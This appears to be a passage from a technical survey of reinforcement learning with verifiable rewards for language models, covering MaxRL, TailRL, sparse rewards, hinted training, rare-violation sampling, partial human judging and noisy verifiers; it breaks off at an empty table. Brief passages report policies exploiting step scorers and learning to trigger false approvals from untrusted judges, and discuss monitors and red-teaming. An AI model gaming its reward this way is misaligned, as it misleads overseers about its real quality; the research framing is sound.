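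A real network usually can't match the filtered model exactly, so training only approximates it. In Dymetman's example, the filtered model would write three correct answers 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate policy keeps to these proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. With these numbers, the narrower policy gets the higher total when $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because its extra accuracy outweighs its larger penalty. Weakening the penalty to gain accuracy can therefore reduce diversity. Dymetman suggests measuring the distance to the filtered model in the other direction, which penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to any of the correct answers.

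Researchers measure this loss of diversity with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that training on verdicts can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. The losses were concentrated on problems the starting model rarely solved, so correct answers to them seldom appear in a group. Zhou held the policy close to the starting model on those problems and trained normally on the rest. Compared with GRPO, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts.

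### Giving hard prompts more weight

Expected reward gives equal weight to equal gains in pass rate. Supervised learning, including imitation, usually maximizes the logarithm of the correct answer's probability instead, which is called *maximum likelihood*. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, maximum likelihood gives a prompt with a 1% pass rate 50 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate.

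Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the two objectives are related. The logarithm has the expansion

$$
\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots
$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail, so the $k$-th term rewards success within $k$ attempts. Keeping only the first term leaves $p-1$, which has the same gradient as the expected reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The approximation is good when $p$ is near 1 and poor when successes are rare.

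Their method, MaxRL, keeps as many terms as there are episodes per prompt. For a binary reward, the score-function identity gives

$$
\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,s\,] = p\;\mathbb{E}[\,s \mid \text{pass}\,],
$$

where $s$ is the score. Dividing by $p$ shows that $\nabla \log p$ is simply the average score of the passing outputs. MaxRL estimates it by adding up the scores of the passing episodes and dividing by the number of passes instead of the number of episodes. A group with no pass contributes nothing, and this is exactly what cuts off the series at the group size. With a baseline, the advantage becomes $(r - \text{mean})/\text{mean}$, which is GRPO's formula with the mean in place of the standard deviation.

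A larger group usually just reduces noise, but in MaxRL it also changes the objective. In the table below, each weight multiplies $\nabla p$ for a prompt:

| Objective | Weight | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 episodes | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| MaxRL, 128 episodes | $(1-(1-p)^{128})/p$ | 72.4 | 2 | 1.01 |
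| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood can be computed for comparison. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched it, while training on expected reward barely raised the low initial pass rate, even with 1,024 samples per image. On mazes, a 3-million-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 84.4% with MaxRL and 43.6% with GRPO. When they trained a small language model on GSM8K, MaxRL was modestly better than GRPO at pass@1, 33.2% against 29.3%, but much better at pass@1024, 83.4% against 48.8%.

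*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports results for Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on harder mathematics. To reach the same chance of at least one correct answer, the GRPO models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts as the MaxRL models, depending on the benchmark. A user benefits from this only if they can reliably identify the correct attempt. An extended version of the paper reports that, within 4,096 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 27 of 30 competition problems after MaxRL, compared with 23 both before training and after GRPO.

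MaxRL can be slower at first. On GSM8K, the other methods reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only at around 30. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of weights, $p^{-\gamma}$, in which $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward and $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood. It finds no universally best $\gamma$. A larger value shifts weight to hard prompts, which have the noisiest gradient estimates and whose pass rates may barely respond to training. The best choice also depends on whether the developer cares about one attempt or many.

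Emphasizing rare passes also makes false passes more harmful. Zheng's formulas imply that, before the baseline is subtracted, one pass in a group of 128 moves the policy about as far under MaxRL as 100 passes would, while ordinary training scales the step by the share of episodes that pass. If a problem has a true pass rate of 0.1% and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the passes are false, and with 128 episodes MaxRL gives the problem about 69 times its ordinary weight. Some real verifiers make far more errors than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a false positive rate of 33.6% on mathematics problems. The MaxRL experiments used image labels, mazes and checkable answers, so they don't measure how much false passes matter in practice.

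### When a graded score teaches more

A graded score can carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict. A six-point rubric has seven possible totals, so its score can carry up to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, and a 32-bit number can carry up to 32. According to the Oxford essay, though, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, however precise it is.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats a score between 0 and 1 as a set of yes-or-no verdicts, one for every possible pass mark. The expected score is the average of the pass rates at all these marks. Choosing a single mark discards the other verdicts. The policy may never reach a high mark, while a low mark gives no reward for improving an output that already passes. If eight attempts at a program each pass between three and six of ten tests, a verdict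 that requires all ten fails them all and gives a zero-variance group, but the share of tests passed still ranks the attempts.

A simple model shows how much a pass mark loses. Let the true quality of the policy's outputs follow a normal distribution, and let training aim to raise the average quality. The number of episodes needed to find the right direction is then roughly proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and quality. The table compares an error-free verdict with a graded score, first when the score is exact and then when it contains random errors:

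| Pass rate | Episodes needed with verdicts, relative to exact scores | Size of grading errors at which scores lose their advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 0.76 |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 1.4 |
| 1% | 13.9 times | 3.6 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the judge's errors as a multiple of the real spread in quality. At a pass rate of one half, grading is worthwhile only if the errors are smaller than about three quarters of that spread. At a pass rate of 1%, grades are more informative than a perfect yes-or-no verdict even when the errors are three times as large as the spread.

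If a quality is yes or no, such as whether a final number is correct, a graded score has no finer differences to measure. Any differences in score between correct answers come from noise in the judge's scoring or a bias toward certain styles, and GRPO enlarges them when it divides by the standard deviation.

A model trained on graded scores can also get stuck at partial success. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to make programs run faster, and with GRPO the policy collapsed into copying the original program. Their method, TailRL, applies the idea behind MaxRL at every pass mark. The attempts that clear a mark share one unit of credit equally, so an attempt that is the only one to clear it gets the whole unit. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, their credits are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55. The step from 0.5 to 0.9 is then worth four times the step from 0.2 to 0.5, compared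 with 1.3 times under the raw scores. On the programming task, the best of 1,024 attempts achieved a 7.7-fold speedup. In mazes, TailRL learned from starting policies that succeeded 0.01% of the time, where methods based on expected reward failed.

TailRL's derivation assumes that a given output always gets the same score. With a noisy judge, the rare high scores it emphasizes may only be luck. If 64 answers are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed, the top score will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average by chance.

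## Rare successes, rare violations and rarely judged episodes

Researchers call a signal sparse in three different situations. Successes are scarce if a coding model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. Penalties are scarce if an assistant leaks a password once in 10,000 conversations. And if a doctor has time to check only one in twenty of a chatbot's replies, verdicts are scarce regardless of how good the replies are.

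### Waiting for a first success

If the pass rate is exactly zero, every episode gets the same reward, so the expected gradient is zero. Koyluoglu notes that no method of choosing prompts can make it nonzero. At a small pass rate $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ episodes on average, and long tasks often have small pass rates. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row and the policy gets each one right a quarter of the time, it succeeds about once in a million episodes.

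*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that even exact gradients, computed without any sampling, can be useless in this situation. Its example is a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each, only one of which leads toward the single reward at the far end. If the policy chooses that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, and the chain is long enough, the length of the gradient is at most

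$$
\left(\tfrac13\right)^{H/4}.
$$

With $H = 1{,}000$, this is less than $10^{-119}$, even though the policy earns at least 125 fewer units of discounted reward than the best policy. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so measuring curvature wouldn't help either. The result applies only to methods that follow the gradient. Algorithms that deliberately visit unfamiliar states can solve the chain in a number of steps polynomial in its length.

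Many training problems for language models are this hard. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems at least once. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed 147 out of 2,000 problems 64 times in a row. After 1,200 GRPO updates on the whole set, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than 75% of those 147 problems.

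If a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, its pass rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. When Zhu and Han gave the untrained model another eight attempts at each of the 147 problems, it solved 2.2% of them. A problem that looks impossible may therefore still give a signal, but slowly.

Qu and colleagues found that adding randomness didn't help on hard problems. A bonus for varied output and looser clipping, which was meant to let rare successes move the policy further, both made the model's choice of tokens more and more random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding the best of $k$ attempts worked less well as $k$ grew. If every attempt fails, so does the best one, so this objective can't supply a first success.

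They also mixed in easier problems, hoping that the skills would transfer. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first but leveled off at a lower point than when it trained on them alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of gradient methods to keep improving a model where it already earns reward.

### Filtering prompts and adding attempts

Dropping groups whose rewards are all equal, as DAPO does, doesn't bias the direction of the update. A dropped group would have contributed zero, so the average over the remaining groups is the full average divided by the share of groups that remain. If half the groups remain, the expected step is twice as long. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore treats filtering as a choice about computation, and dividing by the standard deviation as a choice about the objective.

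Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that every rule for choosing prompts by their predicted pass rate changes which function of the pass rates training maximizes. For example, suppose training selects prompts in proportion to their reward variance, $p(1-p)$, and subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It then maximizes the sum of $p^2/2 - p^3/3$ over the prompts instead of the sum of $p$. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts only about a seventeenth as much as raising one from 50% to 51%, so this rule gives little weight to prompts with rare successes.

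A developer can reduce this neglect by treating easy and hard prompts differently. *Pilot-Commit*, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), makes a few trial attempts at each prompt and uses the remaining attempts on prompts whose success rate falls in a set range. The range favors prompts with rare successes over nearly solved ones, because the reward variance of a hard prompt will rise as the policy improves. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that only about 20% of prompts gave a signal when they trained models to call software tools. They skipped prompts that the model had solved on every attempt in the previous epoch or two, but kept those it had failed. The solved prompts usually stayed solved, so skipping them saved episodes.

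Importance weights can also undo the bias from sampling episodes unevenly, restoring the original objective, as in *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026). A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an average benchmark score of 74.0, compared with 71.2 when trained on every episode and 70.6 with zero-variance filtering. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gain over training on every episode was half a point or less.

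Developers can also vary the number of attempts per prompt. If training averages within each prompt before averaging across prompts, attempt numbers fixed in advance affect only the noise in the gradient estimate. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's pass rate and chooses the numbers that minimize gradient variance. But this can give few attempts to prompts where successes are rare. If a prompt's noise is proportional to its reward variance, the number of attempts that minimizes variance is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets a fifth as many attempts as one with a 50% pass rate.

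*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite and gives failing prompts more attempts. Its method, AERO, starts with eight attempts at every prompt. If all eight fail, it adds two at a time until one passes or the budget runs out. It then discards many of the failed attempts before the update. With the same budget for generating attempts, AERO cut total training computation by 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with slightly better final accuracy.

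Stopping at the first success exaggerates the pass rate. If the first success comes on attempt $T$, the share of successes in the group is $1/T$, and with no limit on attempts its average is

$$
\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac1T\right] = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.
$$

At a true pass rate of 1%, this is 4.7%, so before a baseline is subtracted, the prompt's expected gradient has the right direction but is 4.7 times its ordinary length. At a pass rate of 50%, the factor is only 1.4. Discarding failures also lengthens the update. If training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, reducing a group of one pass and 15 failures to one pass and one failure makes its update about 4.3 times as long.

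A developer may want the extra weight on hard problems, but it also magnifies false passes, as in MaxRL. To optimize the original objective instead, the developer can keep sampling until the second success and multiply the score of one passing attempt by $1/(T-1)$, where $T$ is now the total number of attempts. This removes the bias as long as no limit stops the sampling early.

For problems that still have no success, AERO replaces the group mean with a cautious estimate of the pass rate. After 16 failures the estimate is 1/18 instead of 0, so every failure gets a negative advantage. If the true pass rate is zero, these updates add only noise, because every episode has the same advantage and the score function averages to zero.

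*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) also stops sampling once a prompt has a correct answer, but when every attempt fails, it replaces one with a correct answer saved from earlier in training. This helps only with problems the policy has solved before. The replacement also introduces bias, because the group then includes a success from an older policy rather than the current one.

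### Starting partway through a solution

In a task with $H$ decisions, a policy that starts one decision from the end has to get only that one right. Once it has learned this, training can move the starting point back by one decision and repeat until it reaches the beginning. The number of episodes then grows roughly in proportion to $H$ instead of exponentially. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* supports this approach. It proves that, for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves, a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy if the starting states adequately cover the states a good policy would visit.

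For a language model, the starting point can be the first part of a correct solution. Zhu and Han had a stronger model write solutions to the 147 problems and showed the untrained model part of each one as a hint. The table gives the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

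The training method at first allows hints of any length, up to the whole solution. Each time it visits a problem, it draws the hint length at random between zero and the current maximum for that problem. If at least half the attempts pass with a hint shorter than the maximum, that shorter length becomes the new maximum. Failures never raise the maximum, because a policy that fails today may succeed after more training.

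With only 128 of the hard problems, this method raised the model's average over nine benchmarks to 47.3%, compared with 44.3% for GRPO on all 2,000 problems. On 22 held-out problems that the untrained model had failed 64 times, this method scored 31.8% and GRPO scored 23.9%. The comparison isn't entirely even, since GRPO didn't use the stronger model's solutions.

Hints can greatly improve accuracy even without training. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems on which a policy's accuracy had been zero and obtained worked solutions from stronger models. When the policy's context included a simpler subproblem requiring a skill used in the solution, it solved 78 of the original problems at least once, and its average accuracy on them was 46.9%.

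The drawback is that training rewards good answers to prompts with hints, while users supply no hints. Qu and colleagues train on a mixture of hinted and unhinted prompts. They argue that the skill carries over because models can follow a partial solution and backtrack to reconsider it. Their method solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training did. But the skill is not guaranteed to carry over, and *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example where the best policy with hints is useless without them.

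Agrawal and colleagues correct for the hint by multiplying each answer's contribution by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. If $p$ is the pass rate without the hint and $q$ the pass rate with it, the average weights are

$$
\frac{p}{q}\ \text{for a pass}, \qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{for a failure}.
$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.5$, a pass has an average weight of 0.002 and a failure an average weight of 1.998. The weighted update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient without hints, which is small because $p$ is small. A good hint can only make the estimate less noisy. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues apply the weights token by token and clip them, which adds some bias.

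They compared the correction with their own versions of POPE and two similar methods, BREAD and PrefixRL. The training set consisted of 595 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times. The table shows average success per attempt, in percent:

| Method | 7B, training problems | 7B, benchmarks | 3B, training problems | 3B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 1.0 | 27.8 | 1.0 | 23.5 |
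| PrefixRL | 4.0 | 28.4 | 4.5 | 23.4 |
| BREAD | 5.7 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 22.7 |
| POPE | 6.8 | 30.3 | 6.1 | 24.0 |
| Hints with correction | 6.2 | 31.7 | 1.3 | 25.2 |

The correction gave the best benchmark results for both models, but it barely improved the smaller model's success on the training problems, which is consistent with the tiny weights on passes. BREAD and PrefixRL scored below plain GRPO on the benchmarks for the smaller model. The smaller model's results come from single runs.

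Breaking a problem into parts changes the reward as well as the prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems that the policy solves less than half the time. The policy answers a series of sub-questions and then the main question. Half the reward is for correct sub-answers before the first mistake, and the other half is for a correct final answer, given only if all the sub-answers are right. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for GRPO. But a policy can earn half the reward without ever answering the main question, so it could get stuck at partial success.

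A model that scores individual reasoning steps can also provide partial credit, but policies have learned to exploit such models. Gupta and Joshi describe a safer arrangement that uses the step scorer only when every attempt has failed.

### One violation in 10,000 episodes

Rare violations cause different difficulties, because the policy already behaves well almost all the time. Suppose it commits a serious violation once in 10,000 episodes, with a penalty of 100, and the reward for its other behavior has a variance of 1. A batch of 1,024 episodes contains no violation 90% of the time. The penalty lowers the average reward by only 0.01, but it adds about 1 to the variance, roughly doubling it, because $100^2 \times 0.0001 = 1$.

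When a violation does appear in a batch, it dominates the update. It contributes about 0.1 times its score to the average, while the other 1,023 episodes typically add random variation of about 0.03 times the length of one score. The update makes everything in the violating episode less likely, including the harmless parts, and only further violations can show which parts mattered.

A larger penalty does surprisingly little to speed this up. Let $\varepsilon$ be the violation rate and $P$ the penalty, and suppose that one parameter controls only the odds of a violation. With the usual logistic parameterization, its expected gradient has size $P\varepsilon$, and the mean square of a one-episode estimate is about $\varepsilon(1+P^2)$. The number of episodes needed to see the direction is therefore roughly

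$$
\frac{\varepsilon(1+P^2)}{(P\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1 + 1/P^2}{\varepsilon}.
$$

This is 20,000 for a penalty of 1, 10,100 for a penalty of 10 and 10,000 for a penalty of 100 or more. For parameters unrelated to violations, the penalty only adds noise. A penalty of 100 doubles the number of episodes needed to learn ordinary behavior, and a penalty of 1,000 multiplies it by about 100. The size of the penalty does matter if violations also bring some benefit, because the gradient points away from violations only when the penalty outweighs that benefit.

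Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes penalties of 100 and 1 equivalent when the other rewards are equal, but when those rewards vary, a large penalty leaves the differences among them with hardly any effect on the update. If the other seven rewards in a group of eight have a standard deviation of 1, a penalty of 100 raises the group's standard deviation to about 33, and dividing by it shrinks the differences among the seven to about 3% of their size.

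### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Engineers who estimate how often a bridge collapses or a network fails have the same problem, and they use simulation methods that make the rare event common. *Importance sampling* draws episodes from a different distribution $Q$ and multiplies each episode's contribution by

$$
w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{Q(y)}.
$$

The probabilities under $Q$ then cancel in the average, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

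Suppose $Q$ raises the violation rate from 0.01% to 10% but otherwise keeps the policy's outputs in their original proportions. Each violation then has a weight of 0.001, and every other episode has a weight of about 1.11. The penalty still lowers the average by 0.01, but the variance it adds falls from 1 to 0.0009. In the one-parameter example, the number of episodes needed to detect the direction falls from 10,000 to about 10.

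A developer might get such a distribution by instructing or training a copy of the model to misbehave, but changing the mix of prompts is often easier. If nearly all violations occur on a type of prompt that makes up 0.1% of normal use, the developer can raise its share to 10% of the training batch and give each episode on those prompts a weight of 0.01. The other episodes get a weight of 1.11. Without the weights, the risky prompts would count about 100 times as much as they do in normal use. The developer may want this, but it also increases the influence of any reward for refusing borderline requests of the same type.

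The *cross-entropy method* finds a suitable $Q$ step by step, but it requires a graded measure of how close an episode came to a violation. Each round samples from the current $Q$, selects the worst tenth of the episodes and fits a new $Q$ to them, using importance weights to correct for the sampling. For example, if a quantity has a standard normal distribution and a violation means exceeding 3.72, violations happen once in 10,000 draws. In the first round, the worst tenth exceed 1.28 and average about 1.75, which becomes the mean of the next $Q$. After the second round the mean is about 3.3, and about a third of samples from the new $Q$ are violations.

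*Splitting* leaves the policy unchanged and restarts episodes from dangerous intermediate points. Suppose an agent must pass three warning points in turn before it can cause a disaster, and each of these four steps has a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous one has. From 100 episodes, about ten reach the first warning point. The simulation continues ten copies of each with fresh randomness, then does the same at the next two points. This produces about ten disasters from about 400 partial runs, while ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 complete episodes to produce as many. Each disaster gets a weight of 1/1,000 because the simulation multiplied the runs by ten three times.

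Splitting resembles training from partial solutions, except that the intermediate points come from the policy's own episodes and the weights are known exactly. It requires an environment that can be saved and restored. Copies of the same run share a history, so ten violations that branch from one run provide less information than ten independent ones. If a violation can happen without passing a warning point, splitting finds it no faster than ordinary sampling.

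The weights keep these estimates unbiased only if $Q$ gives some probability to every output that contributes to the gradient. If $Q$ never produces one type of violation, the estimate omits that type with no sign of the omission. If $Q$ makes a type 100 times rarer than the policy does, each appearance has a weight of 100, and the estimate can look precise for a long time before one appears. Long outputs make this worse because the weight is a product with one factor per token. Clipping large weights limits the noise but gives too little influence to the violations that $Q$ undersamples.

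Methods that compare episodes within a group need a further correction. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, consider training that stops some episodes early and finishes only the promising ones. Two episodes can be compared only if training finishes both, so the comparison's weight must be one over the probability of finishing both. If each episode has an independent 50% chance of being finished, the weight is 4. Training must record these probabilities before the rewards are known, and they can't be zero. Clipping the weights or dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the estimate biased again.

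Developers of language models usually look for rare failures by *red-teaming*, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. People or other models may write the inputs, and an attacking model that trains on its own successes works much like the cross-entropy method. But nobody knows how often ordinary users would write the same inputs, so there is no correct importance weight, and the failure rate during red-teaming is not an estimate of the rate in use. Training on these inputs can reduce the failures, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give them relative to ordinary prompts.

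### Judging one episode in twenty

When good verdicts are expensive, a developer can judge a random fraction $q$ of the episodes and use a cheap prediction for the rest. Let $h$ be the verdict a person would give, $m$ the prediction, and $I$ a variable that is 1 if a person judges the episode and 0 otherwise. The corrected signal is

$$
\tilde r = m + \frac{I}{q}\,(h - m).
$$

If nobody judges an episode, its signal is the prediction $m$. If a person does judge it, the signal is $m$ plus the prediction's error, $h-m$, multiplied by $1/q$ to account for the episodes that went unjudged. For any given episode, $I/q$ averages 1, so the average signal is $m + (h-m) = h$. The expected gradient is therefore the same as if a person had judged every episode, even if the predictor is badly biased. Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimator*.

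The cost is extra variance. Since $I$ has variance $q(1-q)$, the correction for one episode has variance $\frac{1-q}{q}(h-m)^2$. Averaging over episodes and adding the variance of the verdicts themselves gives

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\tilde r) = \operatorname{Var}(h) + \frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h-m)^2\big].
$$

Suppose a person judges 5% of the episodes ($q = 0.05$) and would approve half if they judged them all, so $\operatorname{Var}(h) = 0.25$. The factor $(1-q)/q$ is then 19.

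| Prediction $m$ | Mean squared error | Variance of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.25 |
| A good predictor | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Yes or no, right 70% of the time | 0.30 | 5.95 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 9.75 |

The constant guess of 0.5 is no better than throwing away the unjudged episodes, since using a twentieth of the data also multiplies the variance by 20. With the good predictor, 1,000 episodes and 50 human verdicts are about as informative as 248 human verdicts. A predictor that outputs only 0 or 1 and is right 70% of the time is worse than the constant guess, because each of its errors is a full 1. If it output 0.7 and 0.3 instead, its squared error would fall to 0.21 and it would help a little.

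Several common practices break the correction. If the predictor has already trained on a verdict, it will tend to reproduce that verdict, so $h - m$ will be too small and the predictor's errors elsewhere will go uncorrected. Clipping the signal to between 0 and 1 removes most of the correction, because the signal can lie far outside that range. For example, if the prediction is 0.8 and the person rejects the output, the signal is −15.2. Dividing the signal by the group's standard deviation also distorts the correction.

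The probability $q$ of human judgment can vary between episodes, as long as each correction uses the $q$ for its own episode. It makes sense to judge more of the episodes where the predictor is likely to be wrong. But if people never judge some type of output, the policy learns the predictor's errors on that type.

Rare violations are hard to handle even with this method. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 1% of episodes and catches 90% of the violations in the earlier example. People check every flagged episode and 1% of the others, or about 2% in total. The monitor misses one violation per 100,000 episodes, so the spot checks find one per 10 million episodes. Each violation found this way has a weight of 100, which turns its penalty of 100 into 10,000. The signal is correct on average, but the missed violations add about 10 to its variance, ten times the variance of the ordinary reward.

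In published experiments, a little trusted checking has often kept training on proxy rewards from failing. Gupta and Joshi describe several cases where the proxy reward was agreement with the model's own majority answer, which tends to make training collapse. In one study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse if the researchers targeted particular problems, but not if they chose them at random. If labels replace the proxy reward on a random fifth of the problems, without the factor $1/q$, the average signal is still 80% proxy reward.

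In another study, the majority answer earned a reward only if a formal proof checker confirmed it. This worked about as well as training on the true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 for one model. Even a poor verifier was useful, though only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made the results worse.

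How often a trusted judge is needed depends on how harmful the untrusted judge's reward is. In experiments where the policy could learn to trigger false approvals, using a trusted judge on every tenth update was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a temporary one. Preventing a complete collapse required a trusted judge on every second update, and even then the policy kept producing the outputs that fooled the untrusted judge.

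## Random errors in the verdict

An overloaded test server may time out and fail a correct program, and a tired reviewer may approve a wrong one. Such errors are *random* if their probability depends only on whether the output is right, not on other features such as its wording or length. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because every wrong answer is equally likely to be approved. It can learn to trigger errors that depend on those other features.

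### How random errors shrink the gradient

Two rates describe a verifier of this kind. The *false positive rate* $\rho^+$ is the probability that it passes a wrong output, and the *false negative rate* $\rho^-$ is the probability that it fails a right one. Let $r^*$ be the correct verdict, 1 or 0, and $\tilde r$ the verdict the verifier issues. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^- .
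$$

$J$ is *Youden's index*, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong outputs more often than right ones.

To get the expected gradient, multiply the verdict by the score $s$ and average. The constant $\rho^+$ drops out because the score averages to zero, which leaves

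$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,s] = J\;\mathbb{E}[r^* s] = J\,\nabla_\theta\, p,
$$

where $p$ is the policy's true pass rate. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors make the expected gradient shorter but don't change its direction.

The $J$ values of real verifiers cover most of the range. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. On the same benchmark, the language-model verifier mentioned earlier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated error rates of 53% and 23.3% for a reward model that scored programs, which gives a $J$ of 0.24.

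The factor is exactly $J$ when training subtracts the mean reward. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, El Mansouri and colleagues show that the factor becomes $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the correct verdicts and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the noisy ones. At a pass rate of 1%, a false positive rate of 5% more than doubles the standard deviation, so the factor is 0.40 instead of $J = 0.95$. False positives remove much of the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard prompts.

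### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many small GRPO updates lead on average. They group a model's answers to a prompt into a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong. With one of each, the pass rate changes at the rate

$$
\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2 ,
$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is above 0, the pass rate climbs toward 1. If $J$ is 0, it has no systematic tendency and only drifts with the luck of sampling. If $J$ is below 0, it falls toward 0. With several right and wrong approaches the speed changes but the three regimes stay the same.

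Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, noise delays the outcome of training without changing it. At $J = 0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. The slowdown gets worse near the end, because false negatives keep $\tilde\sigma$ from shrinking as the policy's accuracy on a prompt approaches 100%. The remaining error rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$ in the number of steps $t$ if there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ if there are any.

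To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two epochs, with eight attempts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They flipped correct verdicts at random and averaged five runs per setting. The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
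| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The signs match the prediction. Two epochs were too few to show whether the noisy runs would ever have reached 20.8%, so the experiment supports the three regimes better than "rate, not fate". The collapse was also oddly fast, since a slightly negative $J$ wiped out nearly all of the model's ability in the time that $J = 0.3$ took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the deteriorating model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically scored zero, and that these extra false negatives pushed $J$ down further.

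### How many more episodes noise costs

The equation for the pass rate describes average motion and ignores sampling noise. Noisy verdicts make the expected gradient shorter, and they also make each episode's contribution more random. Suppose that the length of an output's score is unrelated to its reward, the same assumption under which the mean reward is the best baseline. Suppose also that a single episode's noise far exceeds the gradient. The number of episodes needed to see the direction, relative to a perfect verifier, is then about

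$$
\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde r)}{J^2\operatorname{Var}(r^*)} = 1 + \frac{p\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2\,p(1-p)} .
$$

| Errors | $J$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
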